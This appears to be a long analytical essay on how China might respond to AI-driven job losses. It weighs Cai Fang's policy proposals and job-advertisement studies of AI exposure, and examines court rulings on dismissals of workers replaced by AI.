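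Cai wants the state to side with workers because they start from a weaker position than employers. He invokes the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Cai suggests rules that include human decisions on mass layoffs, open algorithms in hiring, a duty on firms as well as the government to retrain workers, and regular assessment of how AI affects particular jobs. In the *Study Times* article he adds incentives and penalties, and asks the government to pay early for social returns that come late. His position is close to that of the "pro-worker AI" movement, which, as Chiu (2026) explains in *Pro-worker AI*, objects to research concentrating on automation, not to AI itself.

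Officials can reward AI that augments workers and penalise AI that replaces them only if they can tell the two apart. Cai gives a reason to doubt that they can. He names AI in robots as the technology that will displace manual workers, and a few paragraphs later recommends it, combined with augmented reality, as a way to help disadvantaged workers do more jobs. At the 2024 seminar, Zhang described a factory where machines took over about 90% of the polishing of wheel hubs for electric cars, and the awkward edges that remained created work for people with few skills. An inspector could have classed these machines as replacing workers or as augmenting them, even after they were running.

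A general-purpose AI model is even harder to classify, because the same program can help a clerk draft letters or draft them without her. Her employer decides which, and if the model is free to download, its developer may never know. In their research review *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, Li and Wang (2026) conclude that the effect on inequality depends on whether firms actually adopt AI, which tasks it replaces or assists, and how they reorganise work around it. Their first priority is better measurement of adoption. Cai's 2025 proposals would steer algorithm design and the choice of training data, which happen too early to control any of these factors.

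Other advisers would tax the effects of AI instead of judging the technology. According to a Caixin summary, the economist Luo Zhiheng proposes an adjustment tax on AI monopolies' excess profits and on the displacement of workers, with tax breaks for firms that become more efficient without layoffs. Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, would strengthen the safety net before putting more public money directly into AI, and suggests an "AI substitution tax" as one possibility, according to Caixin's *Former Chinese Official Proposes 'AI Tax' to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026). In Bloomberg's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025), Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Center, a think tank under the NDRC, mentioned a robot tax and warned that widespread layoffs could cause social unrest.

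A tax on excess profits is the easiest of these to run, because officials need only a company's accounts and a definition of a normal profit. Luo's tax break has a serious gap. If Zhang is right that firms mostly stop hiring and rarely dismiss workers, a firm that hired no graduates for five years would qualify. Counting total staff would close the gap but would also penalise firms that shrink because they are losing customers.

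Any gains from a subsidy tied to jobs might not last either. Stephen G. cites 2023 research that found government subsidies were associated with higher employment when firms received them, but that the gain reversed a year later. Bai and colleagues propose cutting statutory hours, which requires no judgement about technology. But the average working week in Chinese firms already exceeds the 40-hour standard by more than eight hours, so a lower limit would do little without enforcement.

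The NDRC's research academy wants to both promote automation and steer it directly. In a November 2025 *Study Times* article, which appears in Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*, its researcher Gong Piming recommends more investment, research support and tax relief for makers of AI and robots, because these industries create jobs. The same article calls for adjusting the level of automation in manufacturing. Robot makers sell largely to manufacturers, so this adjustment would shrink the market for an industry Gong wants to support. His more practical proposal is a platform that tracks the effect of AI by region, industry and occupation, which any form of steering would need.

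The objection about competitiveness is the hardest for Cai to answer, because it follows from his own description of the AI race. If any firm that waits falls behind, a Chinese firm that has to use a less profitable kind of AI will lose orders to competitors that don't. At the 2024 seminar, Lu gave the example of illustrators. AI makes American illustrators much faster, so clients around the world send them more work, and Chinese illustrators lose jobs to studios abroad even if no Chinese studio has replaced anyone with AI.

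Cai accepts part of this. He calls AI a strategic high ground that China must secure and says nobody should obstruct the technology. Penalties heavy enough to change what firms do could easily conflict with that aim. Steering looks more workable in hospitals, schools and elderly care, where the state is the main buyer and foreign competition is weak. Cai also hopes to create jobs in these services.

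### Training, living wages and pensions

In the social security paper, Cai describes three breakwaters against job losses: alignment, investment in people's abilities and social protection. He concedes that alignment cannot guarantee that AI takes the right path. He also accepts that society is less and less able to predict which skills AI will enhance and which it will replace. He bases his case for welfare on this unpredictability, although it also undermines his case for steering.

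Most unemployment benefits depend on separating people who cannot find work from those who do not want it. If nobody can say which skills are safe, a worker who trained for the wrong job is not at fault, and one who waits before choosing a new course may be acting sensibly. Cai concludes that the state should sort people less strictly and cover nearly everyone.

For people who can still work, he recommends lifelong training, with the government as the main funder and no limit on how often anyone can take part. Training suits his first phase better than his second. A six-month course takes up about a tenth of a worker's time if the skill stays useful for five years, but a third if it stays useful for only one.

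In the *Study Times* article, Cai proposes to change three existing schemes:

- The minimum living allowance, a benefit for poor households, would cover more people and pay more, with universal basic income as a reference point.
- The minimum wage would gradually approach a living wage, which depends on what a decent life costs.
- The basic pension for rural residents and for townspeople outside the employee scheme would become an equal payment to every older person, with no contributions and no conditions.

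Living wages are hard to reconcile with Cai's other arguments. If employers have to pay them, labour becomes more expensive and firms have more reason to replace it, whereas in his 2025 paper he relied on cheaper labour to weaken that incentive. The two proposals are compatible only if the state pays part of the wage, which would increase public spending.

Cai thinks China can afford more social spending. In 2020 it spent 17.8% of GDP, about 71% of the average for countries with incomes per person of 12,000 to 30,000 dollars, by his comparison. Closing the gap would take about 7.3% of GDP, or roughly 10 trillion yuan a year at the economy's present size. That is more than thirty times what the central government spent on trade-in subsidies in 2025. He would fund part of this by moving public investment from buildings and equipment to people, since the returns on physical capital are falling.

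Cai would also have the government borrow against future growth. Chinese policy long avoided distributing income before growth had produced it, but Cai thinks AI justifies a different approach. If productivity is going to rise enormously, the government can distribute some of the gain now, which would also help households to spend. He compares this to handing the next generation a good asset along with the debt.

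The pension can be used to test this idea. Paying 500 yuan a month to 300 million older people would cost 1.8 trillion yuan a year, about 1.3% of GDP, before subtracting what existing pensions already pay. In the earlier illustration, AI saved the economy 5% of its costs, or about 7 trillion yuan, if every firm adopted it. If the government collected a third of that, it would have 2.3 trillion, enough for the pension. If only 30% of firms used AI, it would collect 0.7 trillion and have to borrow the rest.

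Local governments run most social programmes but are in a poor position to help. Some now struggle to pay their own officials. They used to promise them at least six months' wages a year and now promise only three. Stephen G. recalls that from 2016 to 2020 the central government set aside 100 billion yuan for an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers, about 77,000 yuan each, and expected local governments to contribute similar sums. At the same rate, helping 1% of China's workers would cost the central government about 560 billion yuan.

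The pension is probably the soundest of Cai's proposals, because it would do some good even if AI displaced nobody and requires no judgement about which machines help workers. But it starts too late for many of the people he wants to protect. Workers aged 45 to 59 were among those who lost most when robots arrived, and the existing residents' pension begins at 60.

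## What Chinese data show about AI and hiring

Cai's proposals rest on a forecast that AI will soon destroy jobs faster than it creates them. To find out whether this has begun, Chinese economists mostly study job advertisements. China largely lacks the kind of payroll data that American economists use to track workers exposed to AI, as Chen, Fang and colleagues point out in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026).

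Office work that language models do well makes up a shrinking share of job advertisements, and the share has fallen most for junior posts. It is much less clear whether AI is the cause, or whether people already in work are losing their jobs.

### What exposure measures

Economists call an occupation exposed to AI when AI could do much of its work. Zhang Dandan (2025), in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?*, ranks accountants, auditors, editors and programmers among the most exposed occupations in China, and cleaners, porters and dishwashers among the least. An exposure score is a judgment about what AI can do and doesn't measure whether any firm has bought it.

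Researchers now get most of these scores from language models. Chen and colleagues collected 752.6 million advertisements posted on China's five leading recruitment sites between January 2022 and June 2026. They reduced the employers' wording to 44,479 standard tasks and had a model score each one from 0 to 1. Greeting walk-in customers scores 0.20 and data analysis 0.75. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by how often advertisements mention them, so a job that consisted equally of those two tasks would score 0.475. Food-delivery riders score about 0.15, accountants 0.49 and Java programmers 0.64. Li, Chu and Lai (2026) used five models to score 5 million Beijing advertisements, so their results depend less on any one model.

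Chen and colleagues' scores agree fairly well with measures from other countries (correlations of 0.73 to 0.79). But a score rises both when a model speeds up a task and when it takes the task over, so an exposed occupation can grow or shrink. Suppose 100 translators produce 100 documents a day, and AI halves the time each document takes. Fifty translators can then do the same work. If lower prices raise demand to 150 documents a day, the work takes 75 translators, and if demand triples to 300, it takes 150.

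Which tasks are left for people also matters. A July 2026 report from ShanghaiTech University adds a second score, "human complementarity", for how far a task depends on judgment, trust and responsibility. According to the report, a model can handle a customer-service clerk's scripts and standard answers, which leaves little for the clerk, while a programmer still has to design the system and fix it when it fails.

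The figures for seven large occupations, with changes since late 2023, show how loosely exposure and hiring go together:

| Occupation | Exposure | Change in share of advertisements (percentage points) | Change in advertised pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java programmer | 0.64 | −0.24 | +14.8% |
| Accountant | 0.56 | −0.68 | +5.7% |
| Customer-service clerk | 0.50 | −0.96 | −2.3% |
| Mechanical engineer | 0.48 | +0.15 | +6.9% |
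| Food-delivery rider | 0.39 | +1.61 | −7.9% |
| General factory worker | 0.36 | −1.67 | −8.8% |
| Ride-hailing driver | 0.35 | +0.45 | −26.5% |

Advertisements for mechanical engineers became more common, although these engineers are almost as exposed to AI as customer-service clerks. The largest fall was in advertisements for general factory workers, whose exposure is low. Average advertised pay rose for programmers and accountants, but they did not necessarily get a raise, because the average also rises when employers stop advertising the lowest-paid posts. If two junior posts pay 5,000 yuan a month and two senior posts pay 9,000, the average is 7,000, and removing one junior post raises it to 7,667. Advertisements for delivery and ride-hailing work became more common while pay fell, which looks like Cai's reverse Kuznets process.

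The ShanghaiTech report and the paper by Chen and colleagues are not independent evidence, because both use the same database and Chen is the chief data scientist of the university's project. But riders have an exposure of 0.39 in the report and 0.15 in the paper. The university's classification is also shaky. The report's text describes telephone sales as the typical occupation under pressure from AI and Java programming as one that AI strengthens, but its table reverses them. The university also cites a correlation of 0.947 with human labels, whereas Chen and colleagues say they checked their task counts only against other machine output.

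### An advertisement is not a job

Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of vacancies because employers can advertise one vacancy on several sites, post it again a month later, or fill it without advertising. The database of Chen and colleagues also grew from 30 million advertisements in 2022 to 287 million in 2025, partly because it covers more of the sites, so they compare shares instead of totals. But an occupation's share can fall even when it has lost no vacancies. If 10 of 100 advertisements are for accountants and delivery firms then post another 25, the accountants' share drops from 10% to 8%.

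The advertisements also over-represent the work that language models do. Information and software firms posted 13.0% of them but employed 1.7% of workers in the 2020 census, while construction firms posted 2.0% and employed 11.3%. No advertisements were for farm work. The largest and richest cities account for 55% of advertisements but 20% of jobs.

Hiring falls much faster than employment. If a firm with 100 employees normally replaces the 15 who leave each year but cuts hiring by 30%, it takes on 10 or 11 people and ends the year with about 95. Job advertisements can fall even when employment does not. In a weak job market fewer people quit, and if only ten leave, the firm needs a third fewer advertisements to keep its staff at 100.

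### Telling AI apart from the property slump

Chen and colleagues compared the last quarter of 2023 with the first four months of 2026. An occupation's share of advertisements ended up about 12% lower for every 0.1 of extra exposure. Exposure accounts for only about 6% of the variation among the 962 occupations.

The exposed tasks declined more slowly than the occupations, by about 8% for every 0.1 of exposure, because other occupations also need them. A company may stop advertising for data clerks while still asking production managers to keep records. The paper finds that employers mostly changed which occupations they advertised, and that the mix of exposed and unexposed tasks within the surviving occupations hardly changed. This contradicts the ShanghaiTech report, which used the same database and argues that employers rewrite the duties in a job long before the job title changes. It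 is also weak evidence against AI as the main cause. If models were taking over one task at a time, those tasks should also be disappearing from the remaining jobs, unless employers are slow to rewrite their advertisements.

The property slump could produce much of this pattern without AI, because property companies need sales staff and sales work is rated as fairly exposed to AI. An earlier report by Peking University and the recruitment site Zhaopin found that the share of job advertisements for sales and business development fell by more than five percentage points between 2022 and the first half of 2024. According to Li (2025), in *Large language models affecting jobs*, the report acknowledged that industrial restructuring may also have played a part. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports a similar divide between more and less exposed occupations. Its series starts in 2018,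 so some of the decline may have come before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the worst-hit industries explained the decline by dropping property, construction and software from their data. The average AI exposure of the remaining job advertisements still fell after mid-2024. To rule out seasonal hiring, they also compared the same months of 2024 and 2026, and the link between exposure and decline became slightly stronger. Property therefore probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Weak demand in general still might, because a firm in any industry that is short of orders may cut its marketing and office staff first. Chen and colleagues conclude that a demand cycle would fit their results as well as AI does.

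According to its summary, ShanghaiTech compared advertisements for exposed occupations with those for the least exposed on-site jobs, using September to December 2023 as the baseline. For example, if advertisements for exposed jobs fall by 23% while those for on-site jobs rise by 10%, the gap is 30%, because 0.77/1.10 is 0.70. By this method, the gap was 2.6% in 2024, 30.1% in 2025 and 16.9% in early 2026, and employers posted about 13.6 million fewer advertisements than they otherwise would have.

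In that example, seven points of the gap come from the growth of on-site jobs. If delivery firms recruit heavily for reasons unrelated to AI, the gap widens even if no office jobs disappear. ShanghaiTech also reports that in 2025 some industries cut more than language models could have taken over, and blames panic among employers. That may be right, but the excess would also appear if the comparison had failed to remove the effect of weak demand.

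According to ShanghaiTech, AI had almost no effect on hiring before 2025, but the Zhaopin data show AI-exposed occupations declining well before then. If ShanghaiTech's dates are right, something other than AI caused the earlier decline and may still be having an effect.

Liao, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响*, looked at a shorter period, the year before and the year after Chinese language models came out. A gradual slump is less likely to explain a change that follows a release date. They found that listed companies offered higher pay, asked for more education and experience, and advertised relatively more jobs in which AI assists people. But listed companies are a small part of the economy. Employers also tend to ask for more when applicants are plentiful, as they have been in China, so the higher requirements are weaker evidence of AI's effect than the higher pay.

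### Beginners and existing staff

Most of the Chinese studies agree that people early in their careers have lost the most. Among jobs equally exposed to AI, ShanghaiTech found the steepest decline in those that ask for one to three years' experience and those that pay 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month. Jobs for people with five to ten years' experience were almost unaffected. The university's explanation is that beginners used to learn by entering data, drafting documents and answering routine questions, and firms now leave these tasks to a model. Graduates were partly protected, but no level of education protected workers fully.

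The university also reports growth in jobs that pay more than 50,000 yuan a month. That result is doubtful because one of the five sites records annual salaries as monthly ones. Chen and colleagues leave the top pay band out of their own analysis for this reason.

The decline in junior posts fits the hiring freeze that Zhang Dandan described to Caixin. In the same interview she linked the stable national unemployment rate to firms' reluctance to dismiss staff. In her work with Zhaopin, she and her colleagues used job application data covering 1.62 million matches between vacancies and applicants from January 2021 to July 2025 (*人工智能大语言模型技术影响下的劳动力市场求职错配情况报告*, 2025). Nearly 60% of the applications likely to end in a hire were for posts that required less education than the applicant had.

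After ChatGPT's release, exposed occupations received more applications, and employers replied to a smaller share of them. Zhang and Li (Li Qiang, a Zhaopin vice-president, not the premier) conclude that employers have become choosier. Applicants face more competition, but employers may want as many people as before. For example, if applications rise from 100 to 125 and the reply rate drops from 20% to 16%, employers still reply to 20 applicants.

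None of these studies counts both hires and dismissals in the same firms. Job advertisements show only hiring, so the claim that firms are keeping their existing staff depends on the national unemployment rate. That rate counts gig workers as employed, so it can stay low while people lose their jobs.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites American research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. It also cites a reply, which applies equally to China, that a general slowdown in hiring reduces the number of young employees most. Suppose a firm has 40 employees aged 22 to 25, and each year ten of them turn 26 and ten young recruits replace them. If the firm halves its recruitment because sales are poor, it has 35 young employees a year later, a drop of 12.5%. The older group still gains the ten who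 turned 26 and barely changes in size. The firm appears to favor older workers, although it has only slowed its hiring. This does not explain why exposed occupations would do worse than others, but they may be in industries where hiring slowed more.

AI can also favour beginners. Global Neighbours describes Xia Xue, whose company switched from live-action to AI-generated micro-dramas and dismissed its whole Beijing operations team. She had already retrained as an AI video editor, but the work had become so easy that the company could hire lower-paid, less experienced people instead. Research on an AI assistant for customer-support staff found that it raised productivity by about 15% on average, and by more among the less skilled. An employer with such a tool could reasonably prefer two beginners to one veteran. One dismissed team is weak evidence compared with millions of job advertisements,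 but it is a reason not to assume that the freeze on hiring beginners applies everywhere.

### Twenty-one million recombined jobs

ShanghaiTech's most optimistic figure is that recombined tasks generated about 21 million advertised jobs between late 2023 and April 2026, or 18.6% of the total, according to Yicai's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market But 'Job Disappearance' Is False Proposition* (2026). In this account, AI makes it easier to switch between tasks, so employers merge work that several people used to share. The fastest-growing combination, improving a manufacturing process and checking quality, appears in more than 170,000 advertisements across 465 occupations.

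If 21 million is 18.6% of the total, the total is about 113 million, but Chen and colleagues count 287 million advertisements in 2025 alone. The university must therefore have used a subset, perhaps after removing duplicates, and nobody can scale the 21 million up to the whole market without knowing which subset it used.

What makes a job "recombined" is also uncertain. The university's comparison of old and new combinations has the same figures as one in an appendix by Chen and colleagues, who call it exploratory. They looked for pairs of tasks that increasingly appear in the same advertisement. They warn that phrases about coordinating and reporting are among the most formulaic in job advertisements. An employer who adds "report to other departments" to the advertisement for an old job may not have changed the work.

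Even a correct count of recombined jobs would not show that the number of jobs had increased. A firm that merges two people's work into one post advertises one recombined job but needs one fewer person. The 21 million recombined jobs therefore do not offset the 13.6 million missing advertisements.

ShanghaiTech's finding on new occupations is more useful, because it goes against the university's own optimism. Very few new job titles appeared between 2023 and 2026, and hiring of algorithm specialists fell overall because growth in large models and robotics was too small to offset cuts elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the labour ministry's high estimate of jobs in newly recognised occupations. It fits better with figures from the recruitment site Boss Zhipin, reported by Caixin (2026). The number of new AI-related advertisements on the site grew by 8.5% in 2023, 36.5% in 2024 and 74.1%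 in 2025, reaching about 2.6 times its 2022 level, but from a small base. Moonshot AI, one of the most sought-after employers, has just over 300 staff.

AI-related hiring surged on the recruitment site Zhaopin, while openings for editors and customer-service staff fell, according to Caixin's *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China’s Labor Market, Survey Shows* (2026). Hiring demand on the site for editing jobs fell by a further 29% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

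### A study that finds higher wages

Fang, Lin and Liu (2026) study a different question in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* and reach a more hopeful result. They used 73 keywords to count AI-related job advertisements in each Chinese city, then checked whether people's wages rose faster where AI hiring grew. The wage data come from the China Family Panel Studies, a national household survey, for 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022, and the sample has 6,905 observations of people in paid work outside farming.

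Wages were 0.19% higher for each additional 1,000 AI advertisements in a city, or about 92 yuan on the average annual wage of 48,398 yuan. Women's wages rose by 0.46%, while men's did not measurably change. Fang and colleagues think this is because AI took over routine parts of sales, clerical and factory jobs, and made the remaining work with customers and coworkers more valuable.

The study hardly conflicts with the evidence on beginners. Its wage data end in 2022, just before language models spread. It measures AI hiring by a city's job advertisements for people with AI skills, and a city can have thousands of these while its clerks' jobs are safe. The study also leaves out anyone without a wage. If four people earn 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 yuan and the first loses her job, the average wage rises from 50,000 to 60,000 yuan without anyone getting a raise. The study controls for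 schooling and age, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Thriving cities may also attract AI firms and pay higher wages for unrelated reasons, and the authors call their results associations. Their estimates do not support their conclusion that only China's main AI centres benefit, because the estimates for other cities are larger, though too imprecise to distinguish a big gain from none. The study does establish that an earlier wave of AI hiring did not visibly lower the wages of people who had jobs. Those wages could keep rising even as beginners find it harder to get hired.

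### Slow adjustment or mass displacement

Official statistics cannot settle how AI affects hiring, because the published unemployment rates are broken down by age and household registration, not by previous occupation. The figures also do not separate firms that use AI from firms that do not. Chen and colleagues had to compare their advertisements with jobs by occupation in the 2020 census, taken two years before ChatGPT's release. The ministry's catalogue of occupations does not list the tasks in each one. The survey promised in the five-year plan, on AI's effects on jobs, could fill part of this gap if it covers the same firms repeatedly.

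Comparing how fast employment falls in an exposed occupation with how fast people would have left anyway can help show whether firms are dismissing workers or only hiring fewer. If 15% of staff leave each year, a complete stop to hiring reduces a workforce of 100 to 85 after one year and 72 after two. A slower fall is consistent with adjustment through retirement and resignation, which hurts young people but gives schools and training programmes some time. A faster fall means that firms are dismissing people. If those people then take months to find work, or find it only at much lower pay, the result is displacement, and a freeze on graduate hiring would be the smaller part of the problem. Social insurance records could in principle show this for the workers they cover.

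A recovery in sales would help to separate the effect of AI on hiring from that of weak demand. If firms start advertising for junior accountants and editors again as sales recover, weak demand was probably the main cause of the fall in hiring. If they don't, AI becomes the more likely explanation, especially where firms that use it hire fewer beginners than similar firms that don't. ShanghaiTech's gap narrowed from 30.1% to 16.9% in 2026, which is mildly reassuring. But the narrowing may be partly seasonal, because the second figure covers only January to April, when Chinese firms do much of their hiring after the Spring Festival, and the university measured it against an autumn baseline.

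## Two dismissals over AI in Beijing and Hangzhou

Job advertisements cannot show whether firms are dismissing people because of AI, but some people dismissed for this reason take their employer to arbitration. The Beijing labour bureau publicised one such case in December 2025, and a Hangzhou court publicised another in April 2026. In each, a company gave a man's work to AI and then dismissed him, and he won compensation. Headlines such as Swezey's *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (2026) overstate the result, because the judges left companies free to adopt AI and to cut staff by other legal routes. But a company that cites AI to dismiss an employee against his will risks paying him twice the normal severance.

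### The map-data collector and the quality checker

The Beijing employee, whom officials identify only as Liu, joined a technology company on 1 July 2009 to collect map data by hand. In early 2024 the company switched entirely to automated AI collection and closed his department. It dismissed him on 26 December that year. Chinese labour disputes must go to arbitration before a court will hear them, and the arbitrators found for Liu. The company sued and lost, then appealed and lost again, according to L&E Global's *China* (2026), a note from an alliance of employment law firms. LeoDex's *Beijing rules AI automation cannot justify mass layoffs, orders compensation*, from a small news site, reports an award of 791,815 yuan.

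In Hangzhou, a 35-year-old man surnamed Zhou had worked since November 2022 as a quality supervisor at a financial technology company. He checked the answers that an AI model gave to users and removed illegal or private material. When AI became able to do the checking, the company offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000. He refused, and the company dismissed him in early 2025.

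The company cited restructuring and a reduced need for staff, according to *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, a Xinhua report on the Hangzhou government's website. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports that Zhou learned only during arbitration that his employer thought AI could do his work. He won in arbitration, in the district court and on appeal, and the courts awarded him more than 260,000 yuan.

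### What counts as a major change

Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss a worker who has done nothing wrong if a "major change in objective circumstances" since the contract was signed has made it impossible to perform. The two sides must first have tried and failed to agree on new terms. The employer then owes severance, plus 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay.

The article does not define a major change, but the Beijing High Court and the city's arbitration commission did so in April 2024. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), their definition covers changes that nobody could foresee when the contract was signed and that make its main terms impossible to carry out, or so costly that insisting on them would be plainly unfair. The standard examples are natural disasters and company closures or relocations forced by a new law or policy.

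The arbitrators in Liu's case decided that the company had chosen to adopt AI to keep up with its competitors. They regarded this as an ordinary business risk, which the company had passed on to Liu by dismissing him. The appeal judges added that any company faces changes in markets and technology and should expect them.

Qi Bin, a Shanghai lawyer, disagrees, arguing in Zhang Yushuo's *Beijing Labor Arbitration Case Declares AI-Driven Layoffs to Be Illegal* (2025) that neither side could have foreseen what AI would do to jobs when they signed their contracts. This objection is strong in Liu's case, since few people in 2009 expected software to take over his work within fifteen years. The judges reasoned that companies should expect technology to change, even if they cannot predict how. The objection is much weaker in Zhou's case, because his employer was already working with AI models when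 it hired him.

It is also doubtful how free the company's choice was. Cai Fang's account of the AI race implies that a company that keeps its manual collectors will lose customers if rivals collect maps at a fraction of the cost. The best defence of the rulings is probably that a company under this pressure can still decide when to switch and what to offer its staff, whereas an earthquake leaves it no such decisions.

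Chen Shiyuan, a judge in Guangzhou who heard a similar appeal, left some room for exceptions. In Workers' Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？* (2026), she said courts should ask whether AI's takeover of a particular job in a particular industry was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. As AI spreads, it becomes harder for firms to resist but easier to foresee, so an employer that must prove the takeover was both irresistible and unforeseeable will rarely succeed, especially over contracts signed now.

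### What an employer has to offer

Even after a major change, an employer has to negotiate before it dismisses anyone. The Hangzhou judges did not consider a 40% pay cut a reasonable offer. Chen and Qin report in *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* that the judges advised companies to retrain staff for more advanced work first. If a company has to move someone to another job, it should make a fair offer and pay any extra commuting or housing costs. The judges did not say how large a pay cut would be acceptable, so an employer that had offered Zhou 22,000 yuan could not have been sure of winning.

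Chen Shiyuan's case concerned Wei, a graphic designer whose company abolished his post after it brought in AI drawing tools. The company still needed "full-project designers" for complex work and claimed, without proof, that it had orally offered him such a post. Wei said he would have accepted. According to China Youth Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026), the company had only discussed severance with him and had never trained him to work with AI. The court ordered the company to pay him about 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 it had already paid.

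The latest ruling comes from Yantai, a city in Shandong province, where a company abolished a cashier's post because of a new finance system. *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), published by the local news site 水母网, reports that before the talks began, managers had recorded the cashier as unsuitable for any other vacancy. The company's own trade union objected to the dismissal. The judges found that colleagues in the finance department were still at work and that the company had not proved that the new system made abolishing the post necessary. They awarded the cashier another 78,000 yuan.

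Yin Feiyang, a doctoral researcher in law quoted in China Youth Daily, thinks workers mainly need new skills, so negotiating over a change of post is not the best remedy. Yin would require companies that automate to find places for affected workers, and would encourage regular training inside firms.

### How much a dismissal costs

Severance is one month's pay for each year of service. A remaining period of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one earns half a month's pay. A month's pay is the worker's monthly average over the previous twelve months. For high earners, the law caps this at three times the local average monthly wage and counts no more than twelve years of service. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double this severance, as the Beijing Municipal Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's *If an employer terminates a contract early* (2025)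 explains.

Liu had worked for fifteen years and just under six months, which earned him 15.5 months' pay, or 31 when doubled. If the award of 791,815 yuan is simply double severance, his monthly pay was about 25,542 yuan, which is high for a data collector but possible at a technology company after fifteen years. If the company had waited until the new year to dismiss him, he would have passed the six-month mark and received 32 months' pay.

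The table applies the formula to Liu, to Zhou's basic salary and to a hypothetical recruit with one year's service. The lawful cost includes a month's pay in place of notice.

| Worker | Monthly pay (yuan) | Severance (months) | Lawful dismissal (yuan) | Unlawful dismissal (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 25,542 | 15.5 | 421,450 | 791,815 |
| Zhou | 25,000 | 2.5 | 87,500 | 125,000 |
| Recruit | 5,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

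The employer would pay the recruit the same amount for either kind of dismissal. The penalty therefore protects long-serving staff well but gives people in their first year almost no protection.

Zhou's reported award is more than twice what the formula gives. Bonuses may have raised his average pay, and Sixth Tone says the award also covered related losses, but pay alone would account for the full sum only if he averaged about 52,000 yuan a month. Xinhua also reports that the company had originally offered him 311,695 yuan, more than he won. He may have won the 260,000 yuan on top of that, but then the total would be even further from the formula.

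Article 48 of the *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily translation, 2015) lets a worker ask for the job back instead of money. If the contract cannot continue, the employer pays compensation, so the right to return is not much use to someone whose department no longer exists.

### Who pays for the adjustment

The arbitrators and judges relied on an economic idea as well as a legal one. Chen Shiyuan said that a company that saves money with AI should also be responsible for finding places for its workers. That responsibility addresses the gap Cai describes between what a firm gains from replacing someone and what society gains. If the firm has to cover the worker's losses, it will replace her only when the machine saves more than she loses.

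Severance is a crude way to compensate workers because it depends on how long they have worked, not on what they lose. Under the formula, Zhou would get five months' pay, which would leave him worse off if he needed a year to find a similar job, and at 35 he is too old for many technology companies. Liu would get 31 months' pay, which would leave him better off unless his search took longer than that.

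The firm that pays severance also does not always benefit from AI. In Lu Ming's example, an illustration studio loses its orders to foreign rivals using AI but still owes severance to the people it dismisses. A tax on AI profits, which some advisers have proposed, would more closely target the firms that benefit.

The penalty may also be too small to change a company's decision. Suppose Zhou's employer had moved him to the lower-level job at his old salary, and the work was worth 15,000 yuan a month. It would have overpaid him by 10,000 yuan a month, which would add up to the 125,000 yuan in the table after twelve and a half months. An employer that expected him to stay longer than that would save money by dismissing him unlawfully. With the reported award of 260,000 yuan, the break-even point would be 26 months.

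### Ways around the rulings

A company can offer severance and ask the worker to leave by agreement, which Article 36 of the law allows. Based on the figures in the table, someone in Zhou's position would choose between 3.5 months' pay at once and five months' pay after a dispute that could last more than a year. Many people would reasonably take the immediate payment, though Liu had far more reason to contest the dismissal.

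Article 41 allows collective redundancies of at least 20 people, or at least a tenth of a company's staff, for several reasons, including "major technological innovation". The company must first try changing people's contracts, consult the union or all its employees 30 days ahead, and report its plan to the labour bureau. It then owes only normal severance. A company could therefore lawfully dismiss twenty map-data collectors for a reason that would not justify dismissing only one. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, says that judges have repeatedly refused to accept AI as a justification for mass layoffs, but the disputes it describes were over individual dismissals.

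Employers can also avoid the restrictions on dismissal by using short contracts. When a fixed-term contract expires, the employer usually owes normal severance but does not have to give a reason for letting the worker go. This works only for a while, because a worker who has completed two such contracts in a row can generally ask for a permanent one. A company that outsources its data checking can end its agreement with the supplier, which then has to handle any dismissals. Zhang Dandan has said that legal protection for formal employees is already one reason manufacturers prefer short-term workers.

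The easiest option for a firm is not to hire, and data on job advertisements suggest that many firms are choosing it, whatever their reasons. Employers owe no severance to applicants they turn down, and proposals for a notice period before AI layoffs would not help those applicants. If the rulings make dismissal more expensive, they may make firms slightly more reluctant to hire, since a firm that expects AI to take over a job in two years has to consider the cost of dismissing the worker then.

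### Whether employers have changed course

The Hangzhou and Beijing decisions are "typical cases", which officials publish to show how they think similar disputes should be decided. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, calls her client's case a benchmark and told the New York Times that people are now far more willing to sue. But China has no general rule of precedent, so courts elsewhere are not bound to follow that decision. Arbitrators in Guangzhou ruled against Wei before two courts found for him. Sixth Tone dates what may be the same Guangzhou ruling to 2024, so it could be older than the Hangzhou decision and not a result of it.

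Hangzhou handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, up 62% from 2024. The court reports that a growing number involve AI and big data. The total covers every kind of dispute and dates from before the court publicised Zhou's case, so it cannot show whether the ruling had any effect.

Some employers seem to have carried on as before. In June 2026, Workers' Daily's *'AI Employees' Are More Useful* described a 32-year-old data developer at a finance company that planned to dismiss half his department later in the year because AI could do the work. In August, *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) reported that Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. These are individual stories, and nobody seems to have surveyed employers before and after the rulings. Companies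 may also have learned to leave AI out of the dismissal letter, which would make any change harder to detect.

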